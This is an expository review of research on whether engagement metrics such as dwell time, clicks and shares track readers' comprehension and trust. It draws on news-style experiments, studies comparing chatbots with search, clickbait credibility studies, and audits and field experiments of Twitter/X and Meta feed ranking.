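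Scoring each visit by how much longer it lasts than the usual visit to that article might be a reasonable way to guess which readers followed it. A reader who spends 40 seconds on the clear article would count as unusually attentive, and one who spends 60 seconds on the rambling article would not. But these scores can't help rank the articles, because the average visit to every article would score zero.

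The same distinction limits how Yu and colleagues' correlation of 0.306 can be used. The selection formula r × k needs the correlation across candidate pages, but Yu and colleagues measured it across people, each of whom had chosen their own pages. Their figure therefore can't be used in the formula to estimate that the top 1% of pages by active time would be about 0.8 standard deviations better than average at informing people. Part of the correlation may come from good pages that held readers and taught them a lot, and part from diligent readers who would have learned from almost anything.

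Articles differ in reading time for reasons other than clarity, such as length. *Analysis of User Dwell Time by Category in News Application* (2019) found a correlation of about 0.3 between the length of a news page and the time people spent on it, and about 0.55 for politics, international news and sport. Ranking by time therefore favours long articles, at least in those categories. A long article may contain more to learn, but it may also use 900 words to cover what another covers in 300.

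### When a different tool changes the time

Recent studies of chatbots make a similar comparison between two groups that research the same subject with different tools. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) randomly assigned 194 people to research a debated topic, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, with either a search engine or a chatbot. Before and after the research, each person listed arguments for and against. They also explained their own opinion, and the researchers scored the explanations for coherence and for the perspectives they mentioned.

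| | Search engine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 329 seconds | 479 seconds |
| New arguments listed afterwards | 2.58 | 2.77 |
| Reasoning score (0 to 4) | 2.85 | 2.82 |

The chatbot group spent 46% more time than the other group, so a company that looked only at time would have rated the chatbot higher. But neither measure of learning differed significantly, and the two groups felt they had learned about the same amount. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen suggest that the chatbot may have been more engaging, or that people had to read through its long answers. With 194 people, the study can't rule out a moderate difference in learning. The plausible range for new arguments runs from about 0.4 fewer with the chatbot to 0.8 more. The topics were also old ones, and most people already knew arguments about them.

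In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) ran a longer experiment on a subject with clearer right answers. For eight days, participants spent at least ten minutes a day learning about nutrition with either ChatGPT or Google with its AI summaries switched off. The ChatGPT group did worse on average in the final test, especially on questions that required them to apply or evaluate what they had learned, such as by judging two meal plans. The participants' diaries suggest this was because people using ChatGPT let the chatbot choose much of the information, and it tended to give them finished products, such as a meal plan, instead of the principles behind them.

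Across seven experiments with 10,462 people in total, Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, found that people developed shallower knowledge from a chatbot's summary than from web links, even when the core facts were the same. They argue that people learn more deeply when they have to find and combine sources themselves. Some of their evidence, however, relies on participants' reports of their own knowledge. Results can also depend on when people are tested. In *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025), ChatGPT and Google gave learners an early advantage over electronic textbooks, but it had faded by a later test.

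Time spent is still relevant to comprehension. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used records of students' work on maths problems before and after the release of ChatGPT. Over the next eleven quarters, the time spent on problems that a chatbot can easily answer fell by 26.9% among college students, 31.3% in high schools and 9% in middle schools. It did not change among ten-year-olds, who presumably had less access to chatbots. In supervised tests without AI, students' memory of how to do the same kinds of problem fell by about 25%. The time they took over each answer in those tests did not change, which suggests they had not simply become quicker at maths.

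On unsupervised work, the study's measure of success rose by 85%. Staff at a learning platform who tracked only homework scores would have concluded that students were improving. In this study, less time did mean less learning, because students cut the time they had spent working problems out. The extra two and a half minutes that people spent with the chatbot in Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's experiment may have gone on getting through text, but a log of time spent would not show the difference.

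### The same facts in five styles

Trexler (2026), in *The Unequal Challenge of Learning from Under-Informative News*, comes closer to the comparison that a feed has to make, by varying the article and testing what readers took from it. The experiment used 2,233 US adults and three news stories of a little over 300 words. One was about a Texas law that lets a state official take over elections in the county that includes Houston, another about the redrawing of New York's congressional districts, and the last about stalled plans for a Supreme Court ethics code. Trexler assigned each person at random to one of five styles:

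- The conflict style presents the story as a fight between the parties.
- The jargon style uses specialist terms and names without explaining them.
- The prediction style concentrates on what might happen next.
- The clickbait style holds back key information in the headline to make people curious.
- The public interest style puts the consequences for policy and democracy first, in plain language.

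Every version of a story contained the same four body paragraphs. The style determined the headline, a few phrases in the introduction and which body paragraph came first. In the clickbait version, only the headline had a distinctive style, and the body paragraphs came in random order.

People could read their first story for as long as they liked, and the median reader took 85 seconds. They had at most 60 seconds for the second and 30 for the third. After each story they answered four multiple-choice questions about it. Compared with the public interest style, the other four styles together had these effects:

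| Time allowed | Change in correct answers, out of four |
|---|---|
| No limit | −0.095 |
| 60 seconds | −0.393 |
| 30 seconds | −0.641 |

The first of these losses is small and statistically borderline. The last equals about a third of a typical reader's correct answers. Short visits are also normal online. Chartbeat reports that people most often leave an article after about 15 seconds.

Readers hardly noticed the difference. Trexler asked them how informative, useful and newsworthy each story was, and combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1. With 30 seconds to read, the public interest style scored about 0.70 and the other styles scored only 0.025 lower. With more time, the gap was smaller and not significant. Style also made no difference to how credible people thought the media were. Most of the loss would not have shown up in a survey asking whether an article was informative,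 as Facebook's surveys do. It would not have shown up in reading times either, at least for the last story, since most people in every group used their full 30 seconds.

Much of the effect comes from the order of the paragraphs. Trexler drew the questions mainly from the public interest paragraph, which always came first for people assigned to that style and was usually further down for everyone else. Someone with half a minute might never have reached it. The clickbait version put the paragraphs in random order, which let Trexler estimate the effect of position alone. The conflict, jargon and prediction styles lowered recall by more than that, probably because people use the opening to decide what to look for in the rest. Still, Trexler accepts that most of the loss is a mechanical result of limited exposure, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of burying information than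 about the effect of conflict or prediction language.

A sceptic could add that the questions favoured the public interest style by design. People who read the conflict version may have learned more about which party had accused the other of what, which the test did not measure. Trexler answers that citizens need some facts more than others, and that the questions covered those facts. The choice of questions is a flaw only if one rejects that judgement. An editor who accepts it can easily fix the problem by moving the paragraph up.

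The losses varied with people's engagement with politics, which Trexler scored from their interest, news habits and a short quiz. With 60 seconds to read, people at the bottom of that scale lost about 0.80 of a correct answer and people at the top about 0.14. At 30 seconds the losses were 0.69 and 0.60. Knowing the subject seems to help readers find the important part of a badly organised article, but only if they have time to look. No other style produced better recall than the public interest style at any level of engagement.

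A feed would do harm in this way only if the less informative styles also attracted more engagement. The experiment can't establish that, because Trexler chose what people read. The claim that heavy news users prefer these styles rests on Trexler's separate work. Part of that work examined over a million stories that sixteen large US outlets published between 2016 and 2020, and found that nearly three in four had headlines with features that especially attract such readers. Heavy users supply most of the clicks, so publishers who follow clicks have a reason to write for them. It is therefore plausible that articles with more engagement tend to be understood less well. Measuring this would require clicks and test scores for the same large set of articles, which neither the experiment nor the separate work provides.

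### Sharing without reading

People often share links without opening them, so a share is not necessarily better evidence of understanding than a click, even though people put their names to what they share. Sundar and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, analysed over 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. In about 75% of cases, the person who forwarded a link had not clicked on it first.

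According to Penn State, Sundar's university, the data behind the 75% figure covered links that US users had shared more than 100 times, and people may treat less popular links differently. Some people will have read the article elsewhere before seeing it on Facebook. Facebook provides the data as privacy-protected totals, so researchers can't follow one person from the link to the share. Even if a fair number of the 75% had read the article elsewhere, a count of shares would still mostly reflect reactions to a headline and a short preview.

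People were more likely to share a link without clicking when it matched their politics, and partisans on both sides did this more than neutral users. Sundar and colleagues also found that users had shared 2,969 links rated false by fact-checkers more than 41 million times without opening them. Conservatives accounted for 77% of those shares and liberals for 14%. The researchers think this gap is probably because 76% to 82% of the false links came from conservative news sites, so the gap is weak evidence that conservatives are more careless with the links they see.

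Sharing can also change what people think they know. Zheng, Ward and Broniarczyk (2017), in *"Sharing without Reading" on Social Media Leads to Inflated Subjective Knowledge*, proposed that some people share articles without learning anything from them but still feel better informed. Theories of how information spreads often assume that people absorb an item before they pass it on.

UT Austin News' *Sharing on Social Media Makes Us Overconfident in Our Knowledge* (2022) describes the first of the fuller set of experiments, published that year. In it, 98 students saw a set of online articles and could read them, share them, do both or do neither. They then rated their own knowledge of each topic and took a test on it. Reading raised both the rating and the test score. Sharing was associated with a higher rating, even among students who had not read the article, but not with a higher score.

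Those students chose what to share, so they might have picked subjects on which they already felt confident. Later experiments addressed this. *Sharing an article makes us feel more knowledgeable* (Reynolds, 2022) describes one in which people shared articles they had no chance to read. Some shared under their own initials, while others pretended to play a prank by using a friend's. Only those who used their own initials felt they knew more about what they had shared. The effect was also stronger when people shared with close friends than with strangers. The researchers' explanation is that people who share something in their own name are publicly claiming to know about it, and they come to believe the claim themselves.

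In the last experiment, 300 Facebook users read a beginner's guide to investing, and the researchers asked some of them to share it on their own pages. Everyone then divided an imaginary $10,000 of retirement savings between stocks and bonds, with a recommendation from an automated adviser. Those who had shared the guide were twice as likely as those who had not to take more risk than the adviser recommended.

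## Experiments and surveys on trust

Content built for engagement could make people trust reliable sources less, for example if a good newspaper's teasing headlines make it look less serious. It could also make people trust unreliable sources more. A survey of overall trust in the news would record a fall in the first case and a rise in the second, although both leave people worse off.

### Clickbait and credibility

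Most experiments on lost trust use clickbait headlines, which may stir up emotion as well as withhold information. In *Investigating the Influence of "Clickbait" News Headlines* (Center for Media Engagement, 2016), Scacco and Muddiman showed 2,057 US adults three headlines each, with a news outlet's logo but no article. Some headlines were plain statements, such as "American Economy About to Boom Again". Others began with "Why" to hint at missing information, or turned the statement into a question.

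People rated each headline on nine five-point scales, including untrustworthy to trustworthy, confusing to clear and boring to entertaining. On a score combining all nine, question headlines rated 0.04 points lower than plain ones, while "Why" headlines did not differ significantly. It is unclear how much of the small drop for question headlines concerns trust, because the scales are combined.

The logo had a larger effect. Headlines with a BuzzFeed logo scored 0.14 lower than those with a USA Today logo, yet people said they were slightly more likely to read, share or comment on the BuzzFeed headlines. Critics of optimising for engagement fear this pattern, but the difference in engagement reversed when Scacco and Muddiman used another statistical model.

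In *Aggregation, clickbait and their effect on perceptions of journalistic credibility and quality* (2020), Molyneux and Coddington gave 483 people full stories with the publisher's name removed. One was about a 12-year-old starting at Cornell University, and the other was about a man who fired corncobs at his neighbour's house. The clickbait headline for the corncob story was "You won't believe what this man shot at his neighbor's house".

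On a five-point scale, clickbait lowered credibility ratings by 0.06 for the Cornell story and 0.05 for the corncob story, but neither drop was statistically significant. It lowered quality ratings by 0.11 and 0.09 respectively, and only the drop for the Cornell story was significant. The paper's discussion section describes that drop as a loss of credibility, but the results table shows that it was in perceived quality.

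*The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust and Learning* (Munger, Luca and colleagues, 2019) tested headlines that play on party loyalty. Participants clicked a headline and read a neutral CNN Money report on the latest jobs figures. In one pair of headlines, the plain version claimed Trump's economic policies were working, and the clickbait version added that Democrats wouldn't like the news. In another pair, the plain version claimed the policies weren't working, and the clickbait version added that Republicans wouldn't like it.

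Participants then reported how much they trusted online and traditional media in general. Clickbait made no significant difference to this trust among 1,608 people from Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, or among 1,303 people recruited through a Facebook advertisement. Munger and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the version they published in 2020.

Trexler's finding that news style did not affect the media's credibility is also about the media in general. Before and after reading the three articles, participants said how often the media are accurate, trustworthy and informative. The result was the same however closely they followed politics.

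| Study | People | What each person saw | What they judged | Effect on trust or credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scacco and Muddiman | 2,057 | Three headlines | The headline | Question headlines slightly lower, on a mixed scale |
| Molyneux and Coddington | 483 | Two stories | The story | Slightly lower, not significant |
| Munger and colleagues | 1,608 and 1,303 | One story | The media in general | No significant change |
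| Trexler | 2,233 | Three stories | The media in general | No change |

These results conflict less than they might seem to. A reader can think a little less of one story without changing their view of "the media", which they have formed over many years. The smaller studies could also have missed an effect of the size that Molyneux and Coddington observed. If an experiment splits N people evenly between two headlines, it has about a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of

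5.6/√N

standard deviations. For 483 people, that is about 0.25. The drops in credibility that Molyneux and Coddington observed were only about 0.10 and 0.07 standard deviations, and they would have needed some 3,100 people to detect the larger one reliably. About 1,300 of Munger and colleagues' Mechanical Turk participants saw one of the political headlines, which gives a limit of about 0.16. Scacco and Muddiman could detect smaller differences because everyone rated all three kinds of headline, so each person served as their own comparison.

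Ordinary clickbait probably makes people think slightly less of the story, if it has any effect. Headlines designed to provoke political outrage may do more harm. In *Clickbait Content May Not Be Click-worthy*, Muddiman and Scacco (2019) found that such headlines lowered credibility and led readers to suspect fake news. Kaushal and Vemuri also report lower credibility for items with clickbait headlines, in a study of 200 people in the United States and India. But their participants chose which articles to read, so people who picked clickbait may have differed from those who didn't.

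Muddiman and Scacco's outrage headlines also reduced clicks and comments, but records of real behaviour suggest that outrage can increase engagement, which would give publishers a reason to use it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 study of Facebook and Twitter in which people shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about their own. The results may differ because people are more careful in an experiment than on their phones, or because the people who react to outrage online are a small and very active group.

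### What a single session can miss

A publisher's readers may see hundreds of its headlines in a year. If each clickbait article lowered trust by 0.01 standard deviations and the losses added up, three articles would lower trust by 0.03 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 35,000 people to detect this reliably. A hundred articles would lower it by a full standard deviation, a very large change. The losses might not add up, since people could forget a bad headline or come to expect it. A ten-minute experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

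The experiments also left out some of the ways a source might lose trust. Molyneux and Coddington removed publishers' names to isolate the effect of the headline, so readers had no outlet to blame. Both their study and that of Munger and colleagues used real news stories that delivered roughly what the headline promised. Someone who clicks and finds nothing of interest, or learns a week later that the story was false, has a much better reason to stop trusting the source than these participants had.

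The people most affected by clickbait may also be missing from the results. When Munger and colleagues' participants had to click through to the story, 31% of the Facebook sample dropped out, compared with 6% of the Mechanical Turk sample. In a summary of a talk on the study, Munger called the Mechanical Turk sample "essentially useless" because it included nobody with very poor digital skills. The Facebook sample did include such people, but most of them found the survey too difficult to finish.

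Publishers' records cover longer periods but are harder to interpret. Editors at the *Washington Post* told the political scientist Matthew Hindman that headlines chosen to maximise clicks had lowered the paper's traffic by putting off the readers most likely to open a second or third article. Munger and colleagues repeat this account, which fits the idea that clickbait slowly drives these readers away.

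Upworthy, a website famous for headlines that withheld information, had more than 80 million visitors a month within two years of its launch in 2012, but only 20 million in November 2014. In between, Facebook had begun to lower the rank of stories that people quickly clicked away from. Upworthy may have lost its visitors because Facebook stopped showing them its links, whether or not they still trusted it.

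### Low trust in platforms that people use anyway

Surveys suggest that people distrust some of the services they use for news. In a 2017 survey by the Pew Research Center, 37% of US adults had at least some trust in information from social media, compared with 72% for national news organisations and 85% for local ones. A study from the same year found that the more people used news aggregators, which collect stories from other outlets, the less credible they considered the aggregators.

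People may distrust what they see on social media for reasons other than engagement ranking. They use Facebook to keep up with friends, and may distrust its news because of scandals they have heard about elsewhere. People asked about social media may also think of rumours and strangers' opinions, while people asked about news organisations think of professional reporting, in which case the two answers are about different material.

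*A Platform Penalty for News?* (Agadjanian, Cruger and colleagues, 2022) asked 3,008 participants to rate previews of two true but little-known news stories, one about a professional wrestler running for mayor and the other about a man sentenced to 50 years in prison for stealing fajitas. Some participants saw the previews as they would look on a news website, and others saw the same stories as Facebook posts.

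The Facebook versions scored 0.07 points lower for credibility on a four-point scale, or 0.09 standard deviations. This difference is much too small to explain the gap in the survey, so most of that gap must come from something other than where people see a story. The experiment tested only Facebook's appearance, so it can't show whether years of engagement ranking contributed to Facebook's poor reputation.

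Other participants saw the same stories in an imitation Facebook feed, below an article from either a trusted or a distrusted outlet. When the outlet was distrusted, people were less willing to read the stories, send them to a friend or share them, but on average they did not find them less credible. A company therefore can't assume that engagement and trust will change together.

Facebook has run experiments on its actual ranking, and it also asks users whether they think the company cares about them. According to internal documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the "Cares about You" measure generally did not change significantly in experiments, even when the samples were large and the product changed substantially. One 2020 document describes such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

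This could mean that ranking has little effect on how people feel about Facebook, or that the experiment missed an effect. People's opinion of a large company probably changes slowly, and it depends on press coverage that reaches everyone in an experiment, whichever feed they have. Comparing users also can't detect effects that they all share. If publishers respond to a ranking formula by writing worse headlines, people in both groups may see them. The question also measures trust in the company's intentions, which may have little to do with whether users rely on the right posts.

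### Trust that reliability does not justify

Unreliable content often does well when engagement determines what people see. Cunningham and colleagues collected the views of platform staff, many of whom had found that posts with more engagement tended to be of lower quality, especially on politics and health. An internal Facebook analysis from 2019 found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to score as low quality on the company's own system. The Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who work on platform safety, examined Facebook's lists of its most-viewed posts and links from 2021 and 2022. Between 60% and 80% of the posts failed basic checks, for example because they came from an anonymous account or copied someone else's material.

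Anonymous accounts can still post accurate information, so these checks are only a rough guide to reliability. The pattern also has exceptions. When researchers compared chronological feeds with the ranked feeds of Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, low-quality content was more common in the chronological feeds, although the ranked feeds also used quality scores. Engagement is weak evidence of trust, because people comment on posts they think are false and click on stories they don't expect to believe.

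*You Won't Believe Our Results! But They Might* (Luca, Munger and colleagues, 2021) came closer to measuring trust by giving people a reason to care about accuracy. The study asked 1,537 Italian Facebook users to rank five headlines about cuts to politicians' pensions, two of them clickbait, and to read the article they ranked first. Some participants also learned that there would be a quiz on the topic, and that more accurate answers would improve their chance of winning €250.

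If people chose clickbait only for fun, the prize for accuracy should have made them choose it less. On average it made no difference, but different groups reacted in opposite ways. The prize made older people and people without a high school diploma more likely to choose clickbait, and younger and better-educated people less likely to. Luca and colleagues conclude that some readers prefer clickbait because they think it is more accurate. In their view, these readers associate the sober style of traditional newspapers with a political establishment they distrust.

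The prize also made people spend longer on their choice, which counts against the idea that they were just careless. Luca and colleagues found no sign that people chose headlines that supported their own politics and assumed these were more accurate. Still, the result comes from one topic in one country, and it is indirect evidence of trust because it concerns the choice of a headline. People whose trust was misplaced could also still win the prize, because every article contained the facts needed for the quiz.

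Opposite reactions like these could also help explain why clickbait seems to have so little effect on average trust. If clickbait raised trust by 0.3 standard deviations among a quarter of readers and lowered it by 0.1 among the rest, the average change would be zero.

Readers also respond to how well a story is written, which may have little to do with whether it is accurate. In a second experiment, with 413 people, Molyneux and Coddington took an article about a new computer chip and made the writing worse with awkward sentences, unexplained technical terms and a muddled order. This lowered its credibility rating by 0.25 points, at least four times as much as the clickbait headlines had. For the Cornell story, people found another outlet's smoothly written rewrite more credible than the original report, whose author had interviewed the boy's parents.

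Clumsy writing can be a sign of careless reporting, so readers have some reason to consider it. But writing quality becomes a poor guide to accuracy when a source, such as a chatbot, can easily produce polished text without checking the facts.

Plausibility can mislead readers too. In Agadjanian and colleagues' experiment, both stories were true, but people found the one about the fajita thief much less credible than the one about the wrestler. When an article from a distrusted outlet appeared first, the fajita story's credibility rating fell by about 0.09 points and the wrestler story's rose by about 0.07. Each change was marginally significant, but the difference between them was clear. The dubious article seems to have made people rely more on what sounded likely, which in this case led them to doubt a true story.

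A company that saw trust rise after a change to its feed would therefore need to check which sources readers had come to trust more. Suppose again that two news sites get 90% and 50% of their facts right, and that readers believe the figures are 80% and 60%. If a new design raises both estimates by ten points, readers will judge the better site correctly but overrate the worse one by 20 points instead of 10. A survey of average trust would show the same ten-point rise if trust in the worse site had risen by 20 points and trust in the better site had not changed.

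## Audits and field experiments on social media feeds

Researchers have studied live feeds mainly through audits and field experiments. An audit compares the posts a ranking formula picks for a user with those the user would have seen without it, usually the newest posts from accounts they follow. In a field experiment, researchers give randomly chosen people a different feed for weeks or months, then compare their behaviour, opinions or knowledge with those of people whose feeds did not change.

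An audit compares two lists of posts for the same user at the same moment, so it isolates what the ranking adds. It can't show whether the added posts have any lasting effect, which a field experiment can measure. Participants in a field experiment also get information outside the feed, however, so any effect is likely to be small.

### What Twitter's ranking picked

The most detailed audit is by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their personalised timeline and covered the page so they couldn't read the tweets yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each participant followed.

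They then showed each person both sets of tweets, shuffled together. For each tweet, people said what emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also said whether its author was hostile to the other political side, and whether reading it had changed how they felt about each side.

| Measure | Ranked timeline compared with the newest tweets (standard deviations) |
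|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| The same, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Distance from the political centre | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

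In the ranked timeline, 62% of political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological one. Readers judged each author's mood and could have been wrong, but the language model GPT-4 labelled the same tweets with similar results.

The last two rows compare engagement with stated preference, which is what people say they want when asked. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline. Yet users said they wanted its tweets only slightly more than those in a simple list of the newest tweets, and they wanted its political tweets less.

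About 16% of the political tweets in the ranked timeline came from the reader's opponents, compared with 11% in the chronological timeline, and readers may have rejected some of those tweets because they disagreed with them. A reader could learn something from an opponent's accurate tweet and still answer "no", so these answers don't show that the ranked timeline left readers worse informed.

The audit's second part supports this concern. Milli and colleagues scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. They then rebuilt each user's timeline from the ten highest-scoring tweets of the twenty or so collected. The new timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ranked one. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's opponents. Tweets attacking the user's own side became rarer,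 while tweets attacking the other side stayed about as common.

The Facebook audit in *The Inversion Problem* found the reverse for race and religion, where users valued posts from other groups more than the feed's ranking implied. People may endorse their political loyalty on reflection, in which case asking them what they want will not reduce it. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply, with no increase in tweets from the reader's own side. They had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement. A platform with thousands might find civil tweets from opponents that people would welcome.

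The audit did not assess the tweets' accuracy, but a later analysis of the same data gives some idea of who posted them. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin et al., 2025) matched 188 left-leaning participants with 188 right-leaning ones and counted how many saw each account. In the chronological timelines, the ten most widely seen accounts included the *New York Times*, the Associated Press, CNN, the *Washington Post*, the BBC and Fox News. The top ten in the ranked timelines included several political commentators and none of these six outlets.

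The ranked timelines also drew on about half as many accounts. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter by then, appeared in the timelines of 48% of participants instead of 25%. Right-leaning accounts gained the most visibility, but that advantage disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for how agitating an account's tweets were, whether Musk had replied to or retweeted it, and its verification status. These correlations can't prove that agitating tweets caused the gains, but they are consistent with the anger that Milli and colleagues measured.

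### Posts that conflict with people's values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with the principles people say they live by, a broader standard than whether they want to see a particular tweet. In September and October 2024, 715 US users of X rated the importance of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that each post expressed. Among posts from accounts the person already followed, the researchers worked out which values made a post more likely to reach the main "For You" feed.

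They summarised the match as a rank correlation. A score of 1 would mean that the order of values the feed promotes, from most to least, is the same as the person's own ranking, and −1 would mean it is the exact reverse.

| Compared with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts that the ranking promotes | −0.23 | −0.04 |
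| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People had chosen accounts that roughly matched their values, but the ranking tended to promote posts that matched those values less well. The correlation across all users was −0.15, a weak mismatch. In a repeat of the study, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so the evidence for the mismatch is much stronger for Democrats.

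Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. Replies made up 6.8% of the recorded actions, but X's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post they hate could therefore be shown more posts like it, and arguing with those could lead the system to show them still more.

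Stanford University's public summary, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, goes further, stating that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The likes and reposts in the table show the opposite. The evidence on replies is also thin, because only about 65 (6.8%) of the 961 labelled actions from 149 people were replies.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has since supported the explanation. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier wrote that the model predicting replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry. Bier also wrote that X had recently multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for friends' posts, which had cut ragebait about tenfold. Bier is well placed to know, but the post gave no data. In the weights X published in August 2026, a reply still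 counts ten times as much as a like.

A feed can conflict with someone's values and still inform them well, so this study provides little evidence about comprehension. It bears more directly on trust, because participants also said which values they thought the algorithm promoted. Their answers had a correlation with their own values of 0.03 for Democrats and 0.16 for Republicans. The difference between the parties was in the right direction, but both groups overestimated how closely the feed matched their values.

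### Switching the ranking off at Facebook and Instagram

The largest field experiments took place around the 2020 US election. Outside academics designed them with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they published.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some users to a chronological feed and left others on the normal ranked one. The experiment ran from October to December and included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

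Switching people from a ranked feed to a chronological one cut their time on the platform by about a fifth. According to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platform than the average US user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in political knowledge, polarisation or other key attitudes.

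Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists the researchers' hypotheses, one of which was that the chronological feed would lower knowledge of the campaign and recall of recent news. The result supported neither this prediction nor the critics' view that engagement ranking makes people less informed.

This may be partly because people's exposure to politics hardly changed. The next table applies the reported changes to the average make-up of a Facebook feed. The last column assumes that people who spent a fifth less time also saw a fifth fewer posts.

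| Type of post on Facebook | Ranked feed, per 100 posts | Chronological feed, per 100 posts | Chronological feed, in the time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5 | 15.6 | 12.3 |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Uncivil | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The chronological feed contained a larger share of political posts, but people spent less time reading it. By this estimate, they saw only about 9% fewer political posts overall, so a large change in what they knew would be surprising.

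In the second row, the ranked feed has a smaller share of untrustworthy content, which is some evidence against the view that engagement ranking favours unreliable sources. However, Facebook's quality scores may explain the difference.

Another experiment in the project removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. These posts depend on engagement, since they reach a feed because somebody passed them on. Users without them clicked and reacted less, and saw 31% less content from untrustworthy sources. But they also saw less than half as much political news, and ended up knowing less about the news.

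Guess explains that most of the political news in people's Facebook feeds arrives through reshares, and that reshares contain more material from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Sundar and colleagues found that people often share links they have not opened. Their friends can still learn from those links, so sharing may be a useful way to distribute an article even if it is poor evidence that the sharer understood it.

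*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a third experiment, in which researchers cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. These users saw more content from the other side and less incivility, but they believed false claims about as much as before.

### Switching the ranking on at X

Everyone in the Meta experiments had already been using a ranked feed, in many cases for years, so turning it off for three months might not undo its effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could test this because X let people choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and about a quarter of their participants had chosen the chronological one.

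In the summer of 2023, researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to a feed with or without ranking and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some therefore turned the ranking on, others turned it off, and the rest kept their existing setting.

| Outcome (standard deviations) | Turning the ranking on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06, not significant |
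| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02, not significant |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | No change | No change |

A small sample doesn't explain the missing effect in the last column, since about three times as many people began with the ranked feed as with the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues think the reason is the accounts people follow. People who turned the ranking on began to follow more of the conservative activists whose posts it had shown them. They kept following these accounts, so even their chronological feeds afterwards contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

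The two groups might also have reacted differently because people who choose a chronological feed differ from those who don't. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

If ranking affects users through the accounts it leads them to follow, the experiments at Meta could not have detected much of its effect, because users switched to a chronological feed still followed accounts that the ranked feed had once recommended. This would apply to effects on knowledge as well as opinion. Someone who had discovered a good newspaper or a dishonest blogger through the ranked feed would keep reading that source after the switch.

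Gauthier and colleagues' main outcomes did not include a knowledge test. They asked, for instance, whether the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were acceptable, and people could change their answer because they had learned something true, been misled, or heard one side's arguments more often. The study's record of what people saw is more informative. News organisations supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the ranked one. Political activists supplied a larger share of the ranked feed (27%, compared with 22%), as did entertainment accounts (52%, compared with 42%).

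The ranking at X displaced professional news, while the ranking at Facebook reduced material from untrustworthy sources. Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things and the companies use different formulas. Generalising from either platform to engagement ranking as a whole is therefore risky.

### Changing which posts people see

Switching users to a chronological feed changes many things at once, including how many strangers' posts they see. Researchers can test narrower changes with a browser extension that hides, moves or replaces some posts after the platform sends them but before the user sees them. They don't need the company's permission to do this.

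In *Essays on Economics of Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025) used a browser extension to hide Facebook, X and YouTube posts and comments that a classifier had marked as toxic. Time spent on Facebook fell by about 10%, and people moved part of their browsing to sites the extension did not affect. This suggests that toxic content was holding people's attention, although some of the fall may be because hiding comments left less to read.

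A related survey experiment tested whether people were better off with the toxic posts. It recorded how often people clicked to reveal a post and how much money they wanted for transcribing posts, assuming that people ask for more to do something they find unpleasant. Beknazar-Yuzbashev concludes that toxicity can increase engagement while reducing welfare, but describes the welfare results as mixed.

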